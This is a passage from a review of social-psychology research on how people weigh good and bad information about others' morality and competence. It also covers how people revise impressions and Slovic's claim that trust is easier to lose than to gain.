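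Whether the effect reverses can depend on the type of measure. Reeder and his colleagues found their contrast between competence and morality by asking what people *could* do when the subject was competence and what they *would try* to do when it was morality. When they asked what people *generally* do, the contrast disappeared. Rusconi and colleagues report that participants expected people with moderate traits to do very skilful things more often than very unskilful ones, and very moral things more often than very immoral ones, by about the same margin. That suggests people think gross incompetence is rare too, which would give them no reason to find success more revealing than failure. However, Skowronski and Carlston did find the contrast when they asked a similar question about how people generally behave.

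Studies of how many acts it takes to earn or lose a reputation also conflict. Rothbart and Park found that both "honest" and "intelligent" take many instances to confirm and few to disconfirm. But if intelligent acts are highly diagnostic, a few should be enough to confirm that someone is intelligent. Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone later used a procedure modelled on Rothbart and Park's, and their results matched the predicted contrast between the domains. Participants may have imagined different things when they read "intelligent behaviour". A person can do many ordinary intelligent things without seeming unusually clever, but solving one previously unsolved mathematical problem would be enough to give that impression.

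### Tests that change the question or the judge

In more recent work, diagnosticity changes with the judgment people have to make. Ziegler, McCaughey and Fiedler (2026), in *Flexible diagnosticity in person impression formation*, define it by likelihoods and apply it to judgments such as whether someone is suitable for a job or likeable. For example, an applicant who politely points out a mistake in the interviewer's calculations gives strong evidence of ability. But friendly and unfriendly applicants might be equally likely to do this, so it would reveal little about whether the applicant is pleasant to work with and should carry less weight in that judgment.

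Another approach is to let people decide when they have seen enough. In *Diagnosticity in Personnel Selection*, Prager had participants form impressions from trait words. He found that both the number of words they needed and the strength of their final impression depended on how good or bad the words were, how extreme they were and how closely the traits resembled one another. He then applied the method to hiring, where participants formed an impression of an applicant from behaviour in an assessment centre. The number of facts a person asks for is a useful check on their ratings because it doesn't depend on how they use the rating scale.

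The effect also varies between judges. *Focusing on the positive or the negative* found that people with an interdependent self-construal, who think of themselves mainly in terms of their relationships rather than as separate individuals, focused more on positive information when someone's behaviour changed. Psychologists often associate this outlook with East Asian cultures, but a difference between individuals doesn't establish a difference between cultures. The American and Italian samples in the 2017 research by Rusconi and colleagues gave similar results, though that comparison covers only what people expect from others.

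Diagnosticity can explain the effect of self-construal only if interdependent people have different expectations about how good and bad people behave, for example if they think bad people rarely do good things. Otherwise, they are giving the same evidence a different weight because they want to get along with others. Researchers could find out which is true by asking the participants who give impressions how likely good and bad people are to do each act.

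Bad behaviour in one domain can also affect judgments in the other. *‘If Immoral Then Unable’* reports four experiments with 1,418 participants in total. In the first, people came up with good and bad acts relating to either morality or ability, then rated each act on the other dimension. Immoral acts lowered judgments of ability more than inept acts lowered judgments of morality. Diagnosticity could explain this if people believe that able people are less likely to behave immorally, perhaps because they have less need to cheat. But a general dislike of immoral people would also lower every rating they receive, and participants may have thought of worse immoral acts than inept ones. Bad behaviour may also make people less sure of someone's other qualities, as Siegel (2018) found for non-moral traits, which is different from rating those qualities lower.

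### Are the successes and failures comparable?

The best objection to the competence reversal is that the successes may be more extreme than the failures. Solving a problem that defeats nearly everyone is an outstanding achievement, while failing to solve it is only mildly bad. A fair test would compare a success and a failure that are equally far from neutral, and these two are not. The arithmetic of the hard problem shows why success is better evidence than failure on the same task, but it doesn't show that success is better evidence when the two are equally extreme.

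Failing the very easy problem is roughly as bad as solving the hard one is good. In the table, this failure favors inability by a ratio of 20, exactly as strongly as the hard success favors ability, so the two cancel out and the effect doesn't reverse. It reverses again only if able people sometimes do very stupid things. Suppose they fail the easy problem 10% of the time because they are tired or not paying attention, while unable people still fail it 40% of the time. The failure then favors inability by a ratio of only 4, and the odds are 5 to 1 that someone who solves the hard problem but fails the easy one is able.

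This assumption seems reasonable in everyday life, where clever people lock themselves out and send e-mails to the wrong person. It is less reasonable in an examination, where they are trying hard. The reversal should therefore be larger for careless mistakes than for mistakes made with full effort, even when other people rate the two as equally stupid.

The corpus in *Impression formation stimuli* could make this easier to test. It contains statements about behaviour, with ratings of morality, competence, informativeness and believability. Researchers can use it to choose good and bad acts that are equally extreme, though they would still need to ask how likely competent and incompetent people are to perform each one. Changes in judgments of competence are also understudied compared with changes in judgments of morality, according to Silver's research on people solving problems in groups.

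## Does moral character outweigh other traits in judging people?

In *Moral Character in Person Perception*, Goodwin (2015) describes two men a daughter might bring home to her parents. One is warm and charismatic but seems untrustworthy, while the other is aloof and quiet but seems honest. Parents who prefer the honest one give morality more weight than charm, a pattern psychologists call moral primacy. Moral primacy is a separate claim from the negativity effect because it concerns which kind of trait matters most.

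### Two dimensions or three?

Many psychologists think people judge one another mainly on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is how someone relates to others, and it suggests whether their intentions are friendly. Competence suggests whether they can carry them out. Some researchers call these dimensions communion and agency.

The idea that people judge others on two dimensions goes back to a 1968 study. Rosenberg and two colleagues asked people to sort 64 traits into groups likely to be found in the same person. Two axes, roughly warmth and competence, described the results. In 2007, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick called these "the two universal dimensions of human social cognition".

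Goodwin objects that researchers' measures of warmth mix sociability with morality. Their lists of warm traits have included "friendly" and "good-natured" as well as "sincere" and "trustworthy", yet a person can be entirely trustworthy without showing any affection. Goodwin's examples are the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was highly principled but notoriously severe with his students, and L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, who was very charming but had a dubious character.

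Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016), in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, tested whether people make this distinction. In two studies, 507 and 414 participants rated people they knew, such as someone they liked and someone they didn't respect, on 18 traits. The researchers used factor analysis to find groups of traits whose ratings rise and fall together. Misfit averaged 0.13 with two groups, 0.08 with three and 0.07 with four, where values above 0.10 indicate a poor fit. The three groups were morality, sociability and competence. Morality was also more closely correlated with competence (about 0.5) than with sociability (about 0.3), the opposite of what the warmth models predict.

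In the first study, the researchers picked six traits for each of their three categories, which may have helped three groups emerge. But the same groups appeared in the second study, where half the traits, such as "compassionate" and "disciplined", belonged to two categories.

People also seem to judge sociability more like a skill than like honesty. Landy and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Brycz and Wojciszke in which people received a mixture of good and bad information. Their first judgments of morality were negative and hard to change, while those of sociability were positive and changed quickly. A study that measures "warmth" as a whole could therefore miss a negativity effect that exists only for its moral part.

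### Evidence that morality matters most

Wojciszke, Bazinska and Jaworski (1998), in *On the Dominance of Moral Categories in Impression Formation*, expected morality to matter more than competence because it bears more directly on whether to approach or avoid someone. They found that moral traits came to mind more readily, that people forming an overall impression were more interested in them, and that ratings of morality predicted the overall impression better than ratings of competence. However, the traits people mentioned most often included "cheerful" and "friendly" as well as "sincere" and "honest", so these results alone can't separate morality from sociability.

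*Group virtue* (Leach, Ellemers and Barreto, 2007) separated morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy) from sociability (likeable, warm, friendly) in people's judgments of their own groups. Participants said their group's morality mattered more to them than its competence or sociability. People may say this because it sounds good, so the researchers also analysed how trait ratings related to positive evaluations of the group, and ran experiments that varied what participants learned about it. Morality again mattered most, and Pagliaro, Ellemers and Barreto note that this held for both high- and low-status groups. But people have a stake in thinking their own group honest, so they may judge strangers differently.

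Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014) made the most thorough comparison for judgments of individuals, in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*. They asked people how useful each of 170 traits was for judging someone's moral character, warmth and abilities. The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, for the traits they used in a later study.

| Kind of trait | Examples | Usefulness for judging morality | Usefulness for judging warmth |
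|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, less warm | honest, fair, loyal | 7.64 | 5.50 |
| Moral and warm | kind, humble, forgiving | 7.30 | 7.47 |
| Warm, less moral | sociable, funny, playful | 5.15 | 7.32 |
| Ability | intelligent, creative, athletic | 3.94 | 3.84 |

When participants rated people from their own lives or US presidents, traits like honesty predicted their overall impressions best, better than traits like kindness. After the researchers set aside the overlap between the two, the purely moral traits explained, on average, almost eight times as much of the variation in impressions as the purely warm ones. Competence mattered little except in ratings of presidents.

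The researchers also ran experiments in which they varied the moral and warm traits of people in 12 roles, including a surgeon, a close friend and a shop cashier. Moral traits had more effect than warm ones in 75% of the roles and about the same effect in the rest. In a final study, readers formed impressions of people from 235 obituaries in the *New York Times*. Information about moral character explained more than two and a half times as much of the variation in their impressions as information about warmth, although warmth and competence also contributed.

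Such ratios depend on which traits the researchers choose. An honest and a dishonest friend may differ more than a playful and a serious one. Researchers match traits for favourability when they test for a negativity effect, but that wouldn't help here, because two equally favourable traits would by definition improve an impression equally when presented alone. Ratings of real acquaintances are more convincing in this respect, since they reflect how much people actually vary.

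### How morality changes the value of other traits

Landy and colleagues proposed that morality shows what someone intends, while competence and sociability show how likely they are to achieve it, alone or with allies. If so, people should welcome competence much more in a good person than in a bad one. For example, skill makes a surgeon better but may make a burglar worse.

In one study, 99 students gave their overall impressions of people described by pairs of traits, such as honest and unskilful. Competence improved impressions of moral people by 1.88 standardised units and of immoral people by 1.20. In another study by the same researchers, 640 people read stories about characters pursuing moral or immoral goals. Competence improved impressions by 1.63 units when the goals were moral and by 0.14 when they were immoral. Sociability showed a similar pattern in both studies.

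On its own, this pattern can't show which trait depends on which. If competence helps an honest person more than a dishonest one, then honesty also helps a competent person more than an incompetent one. The researchers therefore asked 113 students what they would prefer in an acquaintance. The students wanted the person to be moral whether or not he or she was competent, but they wanted an immoral person to be somewhat incompetent and unsociable.

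It is less clear that competence makes an immoral person look worse. The students may have felt that bad people don't deserve to be talented. To rule this out, Landy and colleagues had 225 people read about a man called Mike and say how various traits would change their impression of him. When Mike was very immoral, sociability made the impression worse, and competence had a similar effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. When he was only slightly immoral, both traits improved it a little. In another study of 250 people, neither trait had a detectable effect on impressions of an immoral person.

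Wojciszke and colleagues found stronger evidence in 1998. Their participants judged immoral people most harshly when those people were highly competent. But Landy and colleagues point out that the competent characters in those stories also succeeded. In one story about a good character, a competent man repairs a stranded woman's car, while his incompetent counterpart tries and fails. Participants may have been reacting to the result rather than the skill.

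Birnbaum's finding that likeable traits help less when someone also has a bad trait suggests that some of this may not be specific to morality. The study with 250 people tested this possibility and found that honesty improved impressions of an uncompassionate person and compassion improved impressions of a dishonest one, but competence and sociability did not improve impressions of either. Whether a virtue improves an impression can also depend on who has it. *When a virtue is not a virtue* (Piazza, Goodwin and colleagues, 2014) found that dedication makes a terrorist seem worse, while kindness makes him seem better.

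### The dispute over moral primacy

Some researchers still group honesty and friendliness together as warmth, despite evidence that people distinguish between them. Brambilla and three colleagues found in 2011 that three groups of traits fitted people's judgments better than two, but still regarded warmth and competence as the fundamental dimensions. Landy and colleagues disagree, arguing that sociability can't simply be a part of warmth alongside morality, because its value depends on morality. Two dimensions may be enough for a broad description of how people see others, but a model that averages charm and honesty together can't predict how people will react to someone who is charming but dishonest.

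In 2016, Alex Koch and colleagues asked people to judge how similar various social groups were, without telling them which traits to consider. People distinguished the groups mainly by agency, meaning their status and success, and by how conservative or progressive their beliefs seemed. Moral character could still matter most in judging people, since the differences people notice first between groups may not be the ones that make them like or dislike someone.

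Supporters of the rival models, including Fiske, Koch and Ellemers, later published a joint framework. It has a vertical dimension for competence and standing, and a horizontal one for relations with other people, which includes both morality and friendliness. The framework gives them a common vocabulary but doesn't settle how much each part counts in a particular judgment.

In *The primacy of morality in impression development*, Brambilla, Sacchi and colleagues (2021) make the stronger claim that morality dominates every stage of judging someone, from gathering information to the final evaluation, because it shows whether the person's intentions are helpful or harmful. They call this the moral primacy model. Their review presents research from their own laboratories, so tests by sceptics are especially useful.

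Melnikoff and Bailey (2018) argued that people prefer moral traits only when those traits suit their goals. For example, participants liked a dishonest spy more than an honest one when the spy worked for the CIA against ISIS. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2018), in *Reply to Melnikoff and Bailey*, answered that a dishonest spy is also more effective, and that participants still preferred the honest spy as a friend. They accepted another experiment's finding that people who had acted selfishly liked an altruistic partner less if the partner was likely to punish them. They now limit their claim to people who think their own goals are moral, a group they say includes most people.

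A judge's interests could also explain why the ranking changes with the role. *Appearing competent or moral?* explains that morality usually benefits other people, while competence mainly benefits its owner. But a mechanic's competence also benefits the customer. In *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis* (Stasiuk, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2023), 413 Polish participants read about a financial adviser, a mechanic or a doctor who either solved a client's problem or made a mistake, and who wanted either to help or to make money. They rated the expert from −5 to 5.

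| Expert | Made a mistake | Solved the problem | Acted for profit | Wanted to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser | −1.61 | 2.59 | −0.17 | 1.54 |
| Mechanic | −1.28 | 2.51 | −0.34 | 1.44 |
| Doctor | −2.23 | 2.14 | −1.33 | 1.59 |

Success mattered more than intention for all three experts. But two of the three questions behind these ratings were whether participants would use the expert or recommend them, which concern the service more than the person. Wanting to make money is also a mild vice, and participants rated the profit-seeking adviser's morality as slightly positive. The study also varied whether the expert succeeded, so, as with the 1998 stories, people may have rewarded the outcome rather than the skill.

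Across the three experiments, however, participants' ratings of the experts' morality predicted their overall impressions at least as well as their ratings of competence did (0.55 and 0.44). The two ratings weren't independent, since mistakes lowered ratings of morality and selfish motives lowered ratings of competence. *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2019) found in six studies with 1,567 participants that people use moral information to judge competence even though they think the two are unrelated. So the results for experts show that success can matter more than motive, but not that people stop caring about an expert's character.

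### Moral primacy doesn't imply a negativity effect

Morality could matter more than other traits, such as competence, and immoral acts could outweigh moral ones, but either could be true without the other. Suppose a judge who already knows good and bad things about someone learns of one more act. The table uses invented numbers to show how much that act changes the judge's overall impression. The good and bad acts within each domain are equally extreme.

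| | Moral act | Immoral act | Skilful act | Inept act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral primacy only | +4 | −4 | +1 | −1 |
| Negativity effect only | +1 | −3 | +4 | −4 |

An experiment that compares only bad acts can easily confuse how much people care about a trait with how strong the evidence about it is. In the earlier examples, a theft was much stronger evidence about honesty than failing a very hard problem was about ability, so a judge who cared equally about both traits would still react more to the theft. The same judge would react more to a solved problem than to a returned wallet. *Negativity and positivity effects in person perception and inference* (1992) reports the same contrast in two experiments with 190 students.

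This may help to explain the results of *Changing impressions in competence-oriented domains* (Luttrell, Sacchi and Brambilla, 2022), in which participants learned something new about a job candidate. Learning that he was immoral changed their overall impression of him, and their willingness to hire him, more than learning that he was incompetent. Good news about his morality did not reliably have more effect than good news about his competence. In three earlier experiments, reported in *Changing impressions* (Brambilla, Carraro and colleagues, 2019), moral information changed impressions more than information about competence or sociability, so the exception for good news may be specific to hiring.

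Moral traits can also outweigh other traits when immorality doesn't clearly count for more than morality. In Landy and colleagues' study of 250 people, participants first rated a person who was either extremely moral or extremely immoral on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 90.9 and 11.3, almost equally far from the midpoint, yet moral traits still had more effect than competence or sociability on how participants expected their impressions to change. The ends of the scale may have hidden a difference between the moral and immoral cases, though, as in the earlier comparisons of consistent people.

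In an experiment in *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*, about 600 participants gave a moral person an average liking score of 4.51, an immoral one 3.38, and one about whom they had no moral information 4.22. The neutral score is useful because it separates the two effects. Immoral information lowered liking by 0.84 points, while moral information raised it by only 0.29. If the moral and immoral information were equally extreme, this would be good evidence that bad acts count for more, but it wouldn't show whether morality matters more than competence. Conversely, the finding that moral traits explain eight times as much variation as warm ones doesn't show whether people were rewarding honesty or punishing dishonesty.

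## Are good impressions revised more easily than bad ones?

The weight of an act is how much it changes a judge's opinion of someone. Revision is how far an existing opinion moves when later acts contradict it, so it depends on how sure the judge was as well as on the weight of the new acts. Suppose two people both think a colleague is slightly dishonest, one because of a rumour and the other after ten years in the same office. If the colleague then admits an expensive mistake, the one who heard the rumour should change her mind more.

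A simple learning rule separates the two quantities:

new rating = old rating + k × (rating the new act suggests − old rating)

Here k is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the judge is less sure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge rates a bad person 30 out of 100 and a good person 70, and that k is 0.4 for the bad person and 0.2 for the good one because she is less sure about the bad person. If each then does something that suggests a rating of 50, the bad person's rating rises by 8 points and the good person's falls by 4. But if the good person does something that suggests a rating of 10, his rating falls by 12. A good impression can therefore change more than a bad one, even when the judge is surer of it, if the new behavior is further from her current rating.

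### How many acts does it take?

In 1986, Myron Rothbart and Bernadette Park asked people how many acts it takes to confirm or disconfirm a trait. Good traits such as honesty were hard to confirm and easy to disconfirm. The opposite was true of bad traits, according to Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone in *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited*.

This doesn't show that people cling to bad opinions. In the earlier example, it took six returned wallets to outweigh one theft only because each return was weak evidence. *The Role of the Baserate Frequency of Correspondent Behavior and Trait Stereotypes* (Moore, Behrends and colleagues, 2015) supports this reading. Its participants said how common various kinds of behaviour are and how people with a given trait behave. The frequency of the behaviour seemed to determine how many acts people required, because it shaped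 what they expected of someone with the trait.

The counts also vary with the trait. Tausch and colleagues found a strong negativity effect for warmth but a weaker one or none for competence. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* (2017) found little evidence of the expected asymmetries for either trait, so the numbers people give in a questionnaire may not carry over to other tasks.

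In 1992, Skowronski and Carlston applied their diagnosticity theory to how people revise impressions. They found that impressions based on highly diagnostic acts change less when later acts contradict them. This should mostly apply to bad impressions of someone's honesty and good impressions of someone's ability.

Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien studied when people say that someone has changed. According to Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point*, a summary of their 2016 paper, people need more evidence to see an improvement in someone's moral character than to see a decline. However, people say that someone has changed only once their impression has shifted past some threshold, so a neighbour could think a little better of a reformed gossip every week and still not be ready to say that she has changed.

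### One act can reverse a good impression

Jeremy Cone and Melissa Ferguson (2015) studied implicit evaluations, which researchers infer from how people respond in a task rather than from what they say they think. Several theories held that these evaluations change only slowly, through repeated experience. Cone and Ferguson showed participants 100 instances of behaviour that gave a consistently good impression of a man called Bob. They then told participants that Bob had recently mutilated a small animal. This one fact turned participants' implicit evaluation of him from positive to negative.

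In another of their experiments, good evaluations were more likely to reverse like this than bad ones. In a third, evaluations reversed only if Bob was personally responsible for the bad act, not if he was just incidentally connected with one. People therefore seem to have drawn a conclusion about what kind of person he was. If they had merely linked his face with something horrible, his responsibility should have made little difference.

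In *A Process Dissociation Model of Implicit Rapid Revision*, Cone and Calanchini (2021) examined the reversal with two tasks. In one, participants saw a face for 75 milliseconds, then a Chinese character, and said whether the character was more or less pleasant than average. People tend to call the character pleasant more often after seeing a face they like. The table shows how often participants called it pleasant before and after they learned something terrible about the man they had come to like.

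| Experiment | Face | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 participants | Bob | 59% | 42% |
| 224 participants | Strangers | 52% | 61% |
| 459 participants | Kevin | 62% | 43% |
| 459 participants | Strangers | 47% | 56% |

Part of the reversal comes from comparison with other people. About a third of the change in the gap arose because participants responded more favourably to the strangers after the revelation, although the strangers had done nothing. But responses to Bob and Kevin themselves also became much less favourable. In the larger experiment, this happened even though nobody warned participants that the new fact might contradict what they knew.

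The other task was the implicit association test, which compares how fast people sort faces and words when Bob shares a key with good words and when he shares one with bad words. Among 350 participants, those who learned that Bob had been convicted of child molestation scored an average of 0.16, compared with 0.53 for those who learned that he had bought a soda. Both scores are positive, so the conviction weakened the good impression but did not reverse it. Every participant sorted Bob with the good words first, which may have favoured him. None of the three experiments included a bad man who did something wonderful, so they can't show whether bad impressions are harder to reverse than good ones.

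### Are people less sure about bad people?

Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*. They argued that people hold bad opinions of others less firmly than good ones, which makes it easier to forgive someone they have misjudged.

Their participants learned about two "agents" who decided whether to give another person painful electric shocks for money. In the first study, each agent made 50 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. Participants predicted each choice and then saw the answer. After every third choice, they rated the agent from nasty (0) to nice (100) and said how uncertain they were. The researchers generated the agents' choices with a formula:

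value of the harmful option = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

The parameter κ (kappa) is the agent's aversion to causing harm, from 0 to 1. An agent takes the harmful option when the money per extra shock, in pounds, exceeds κ/(1 − κ). The bad agent had a κ of 0.3 and would give an extra shock for more than about £0.43. The good agent had a κ of 0.7 and wanted more than about £2.30. Offered £10 for ten extra shocks, the bad agent would accept and the good agent would refuse.

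The researchers could calculate how much each choice revealed about κ, so they matched the evidence about the two agents so that an ideal Bayesian learner would learn about both in almost the same way. Stories about thefts and returned wallets don't allow this, because a theft is usually better evidence of character than a returned wallet.

To measure how participants learned, the researchers used a model that represents a belief about κ as a bell curve. Its mean, μ, is the participant's best guess, and its variance, σ, is the participant's uncertainty. The calculation uses the log odds of κ, which keeps the guess between 0 and 1. The model repeats four steps for every choice:

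1. The uncertainty grows by e^ω, which allows for the possibility that the agent has changed. The parameter ω (omega) is the volatility of the belief.
2. The participant uses the current guess to predict the choice. A parameter β sets how closely predictions follow the guess.
3. The participant sees the choice, which reduces the uncertainty a little. The prediction error, δ, is the gap between the choice and what the participant expected.
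4. The guess moves by the uncertainty multiplied by the error, so new μ = old μ + σδ.

A participant with a higher ω stays more uncertain, so the same error changes their guess more. Older learning models, known as Rescorla–Wagner models, multiply the error by a fixed learning rate. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* explains that this model replaces the fixed rate with the participant's uncertainty, which changes from choice to choice. This model also fitted participants' predictions better than the older ones did.

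In the first study, with 38 participants, the average ω was −3.78 for the bad agent and −4.21 for the good one. At these values, uncertainty grows about 50% more before each of the bad agent's choices (0.023) than before each of the good agent's (0.015). Participants also rated their uncertainty higher for the bad agent (28.6 out of 100) than for the good one (20.6). Siegel and colleagues found the same pattern in online studies of 163 and 135 people. When another group learned about basketball players instead, beliefs about unskilled players were no more volatile than beliefs about skilled ones.

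The evidence is less consistent without the model. In the second study, participants changed their ratings of the bad agent more than their ratings of the good agent from one rating to the next (9.8 points against 7.9). In the first and third studies the difference could have been chance, but it was reliable when the researchers combined the studies.

Siegel and colleagues suggest that bad agents seem threatening, and that threat makes people less certain and quicker to learn. They found little sign that bad behaviour was simply more surprising, since 30 people who predicted how most others would choose expected a κ of about 0.45, slightly closer to the bad agent's than to the good agent's. But they never varied how threatening an agent seemed while keeping its choices the same, so the threat explanation remains a plausible guess.

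The bad agent may also have been harder to classify. By the end of the second study, participants rated the bad agent 42 on average, only just on the nasty side, and the good agent 81. Participants could have been unsure whether someone they rated 42 was nasty or nice. This could explain the uncertainty they reported, but it is less clear whether it explains the difference in their predictions.

People commonly seem to be less certain about bad people than good ones, but later research with the task found that the size of this difference depends on who is judging. *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* (2019) found the difference among men in prison, but it was smaller in those who had been exposed to more violence, who were less certain overall. *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* (2020)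 found a much smaller difference in 20 people with untreated borderline personality disorder, which often involves unstable relationships, than in 106 people without it.

### How both results can be true

In most of the studies by Siegel and colleagues, the agents behaved consistently. These studies show how people learn about someone, not how they react when that person contradicts an established impression.

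The sixth study tested this directly. Each of 364 people watched one agent make 30 choices, and the agent's κ rose or fell by 0.2 for the last six. Participants changed their ratings by 19.0 points on average for bad agents and 14.9 for good ones, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistration. But ratings also changed more when the agent got worse (22.1 points) than when it improved (11.5 points).

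The most relevant comparison is between a good agent who gets worse and a bad agent who gets better. Both end up with a κ of 0.5. If the four groups were about equal in size, the averages imply that the good agent's rating fell by 6 or 7 points more than the bad agent's rose, even though participants had been surer of the good impression.

This result calls for caution because the ratings may not have started equally far from the middle of the scale. If they were similar to those in the second study, a good agent's rating had much more room to fall than a bad agent's had to rise. The scale may also explain why participants revised their opinions more when bad agents improved than when good agents did, since the good agents' ratings were already near the top. A better test would compare people's predictions after the change, or ask them to rate the agents against someone with a κ of 0.5.

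Siegel and colleagues propose that ratings of good agents dropped so much because a good person who starts behaving badly seems like a new threat, and this quickly unsettles a previously stable opinion. Participants did become less certain about these agents after the change, and those whose uncertainty grew more also lowered their ratings more.

How extreme the acts are should also matter. Suppose a judge is 99% sure that Bob is a good man, then learns of an act that a cruel man is 1,000 times as likely as a good man to commit. The odds go from 99 to 1 in his favour to about 10 to 1 against him. Evidence this strong overwhelms almost any difference in how sure people were beforehand. Taking a few pounds to give someone a painful but harmless shock is much weaker evidence, so the judge's prior uncertainty can matter more. Siegel and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend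 to crimes such as assault and murder.

People may also answer differently when choosing a word to describe someone than when predicting what that person will do. A participant who has watched the bad agent turn down several tempting offers will probably start to predict refusals, and several of the studies paid a bonus for correct predictions. The same participant might want to see many more refusals before calling the agent kind. In a comment on the research, *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, Todorov (2018) makes a similar distinction. He notes that people often condemn someone for one immoral act but leave themselves more room to reconsider a bad opinion than a good one.

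### Changing what the first act meant

A bad impression may change quickly if people learn that they misunderstood the act behind it. The wallet example assumed that the man really had stolen the money, so good acts had to outweigh the theft. If he was taking back his own money, there was no theft to outweigh. *Can we undo our first impressions*, a research summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that this kind of reinterpretation was important in changing implicit evaluations. Those evaluations changed considerably less when the new facts didn't prompt people to reinterpret what they already knew.

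Even then, some of the first impression may remain. Korkmaz and Ferguson (2022), in *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors*, ran two experiments about someone who harmed one person to save another. Learning the reason for the harm reversed participants' implicit evaluations of the person who caused it, but participants still associated that person with threat. This is partly reasonable, because someone who will use violence for a good cause can still be dangerous. The results are from a conference poster, so they need a fuller test.

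It is less clear whether a report of a bad act still influences people after they learn that the act never happened. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) tested this with retracted claims about people, including one that a man had cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree while they were out, and found mixed evidence across its experiments. Research on trust has studied in more detail the separate question of how people respond when the accused person apologises or denies the act.

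People may also revise an impression only for the setting in which they received the new information. In *A second chance for first impressions* (2024), participants saw faces paired with good or bad statements in one setting and with contrary information in another, then evaluated the faces in a third. In the third setting, healthy participants went back to their first impressions, preferring the faces that had started with good statements. This happened with both good and bad first impressions, so an experiment that measures revision only once, right after the new information, may overestimate how much people have changed their minds in either direction.

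## Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

People who live near a nuclear plant may have no opinion of its managers' characters, but they still have to decide whether to believe a manager who says a leak is harmless. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that such trust usually develops slowly but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". His claim that events that lower trust have more effect than events that raise it is known as the trust-asymmetry principle.

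The evidence came from a survey in April 1992. Slovic and his colleagues described 45 hypothetical news events at a nuclear plant, 26 good and 19 bad, to 103 people. Participants said whether each event would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and by how much. The good events included careful training of employees and five years without problems, and the bad ones included falsified records and employees drunk on the job. According to the data record, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), the plant was fictitious and participants rated each event as though it were the only one.

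Slovic reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, report the average of all answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad events lowered trust by 4.73 points, while good events raised it by 3.07. This asymmetry is clear, but much milder than trust vanishing in an instant. If the effects simply add up, three average good events almost make up for two average bad ones.

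Participants were also predicting how they would react to a plant they had never dealt with, so the survey couldn't measure trust they had gained or lost. Someone who already believes that trust is easily destroyed might give answers that match that belief, regardless of how they would react in real life.

### Slovic's reasons

Slovic thought bad events were easier to notice than good ones. An accident or a lie happens on a particular day, but nobody hears about a day when a plant runs safely. News coverage may widen the gap by focusing on bad events, although Eiser and White note that researchers disagree about this. Visibility may well matter outside the laboratory, but it can't explain the survey's result, because participants read about every event.

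He also argued that people give bad events more weight even when they also know about good ones. This is his only reason that the ratings test at all directly. Cue diagnosticity could explain the extra weight, since a badly run plant may keep good records for years, but a well-run one hardly ever falsifies its records.

Bad news may also seem more credible. In a 2001 study, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich gave people hypothetical information that a food colouring was either safe or harmful. On average, people trusted the messages about harm more. This could be reasonable if they suspected that the reassuring messages came from a manufacturer, which would profit from being believed.

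Finally, distrust can last because people avoid those they distrust and so miss the good behaviour that might change their minds, as Denrell argued about bad first impressions. A small change of opinion can be enough to cause this. The loan in the earlier example was worth making only if the chance that the borrower was honest was above about 91%, so a lender who goes from 92% sure to 90% sure should stop lending, and will then see no more repayments. The lender may never trust the borrower again, even though the bad news was weak and an equally strong good report would have cancelled it.

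### Were the good and bad events comparable?

Part of the gap between 4.73 and 3.07 may come from the choice of events, because the survey doesn't show that the good events were as extreme as the bad ones. Some were opposites, such as good and poor record keeping, but opposites needn't be equally extreme. People expect a nuclear plant to keep good records, so keeping them is only mildly good, while failing to keep them is alarming. It is also hard to name a good event that is as extreme as falsifying records.

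The events also differed in specificity. "An accident occurs at a plant in another state" describes one occasion, while careful training of employees describes how a plant operates all the time. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, sorted Slovic's items into single events and general policies, then ran a new study with items written to make the distinction clearer. The table shows the results for nuclear power.

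| Items | Scale | Bad news lowered trust by | Good news raised trust by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's events | −7 to +7 | 5.10 | 2.50 |
| Slovic's policies | −7 to +7 | 4.35 | 3.64 |
| New events | −3 to +3 | 1.55 | 0.83 |
| New policies | −3 to +3 | 1.68 | 1.69 |

The asymmetry was large for single events, much smaller for Slovic's policies, and absent for the new study's policies. In the new study's questions about the pharmaceutical industry, good policies affected trust more than bad ones, although bad events still affected it more than good events. The new study was small, with only about 36 people in the nuclear comparison, but its results agree with the reanalysis of Slovic's larger sample.

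A policy may have more effect than a single good event because it describes many good acts at once. But participants only had to imagine that a policy was in force. A real plant that announces careful training still has to convince people that the training takes place.

Some policies can also raise trust without revealing anything good about the managers. The good event that raised trust most in Slovic's survey was giving a local board the authority to close the plant. This would reassure residents who thought the managers were dishonest, because the board could stop the managers from doing harm.

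### The role of prior attitudes

Many people disliked nuclear power before they read about the fictitious plant. People tend to accept news that fits what they already think and find reasons to doubt news that doesn't. If most participants start out distrustful, bad news can appear to affect trust more than good news on average, even if it isn't inherently more influential.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that news changes people's trust by 4 points when it fits their attitude and by 2 points when it doesn't, and that it changes undecided people's trust by 3 points whether the news is good or bad. A survey of 60 distrustful, 20 undecided and 20 trusting people would then give these results.

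| Group | Bad news lowers trust by | Good news raises trust by |
|---|---|---|
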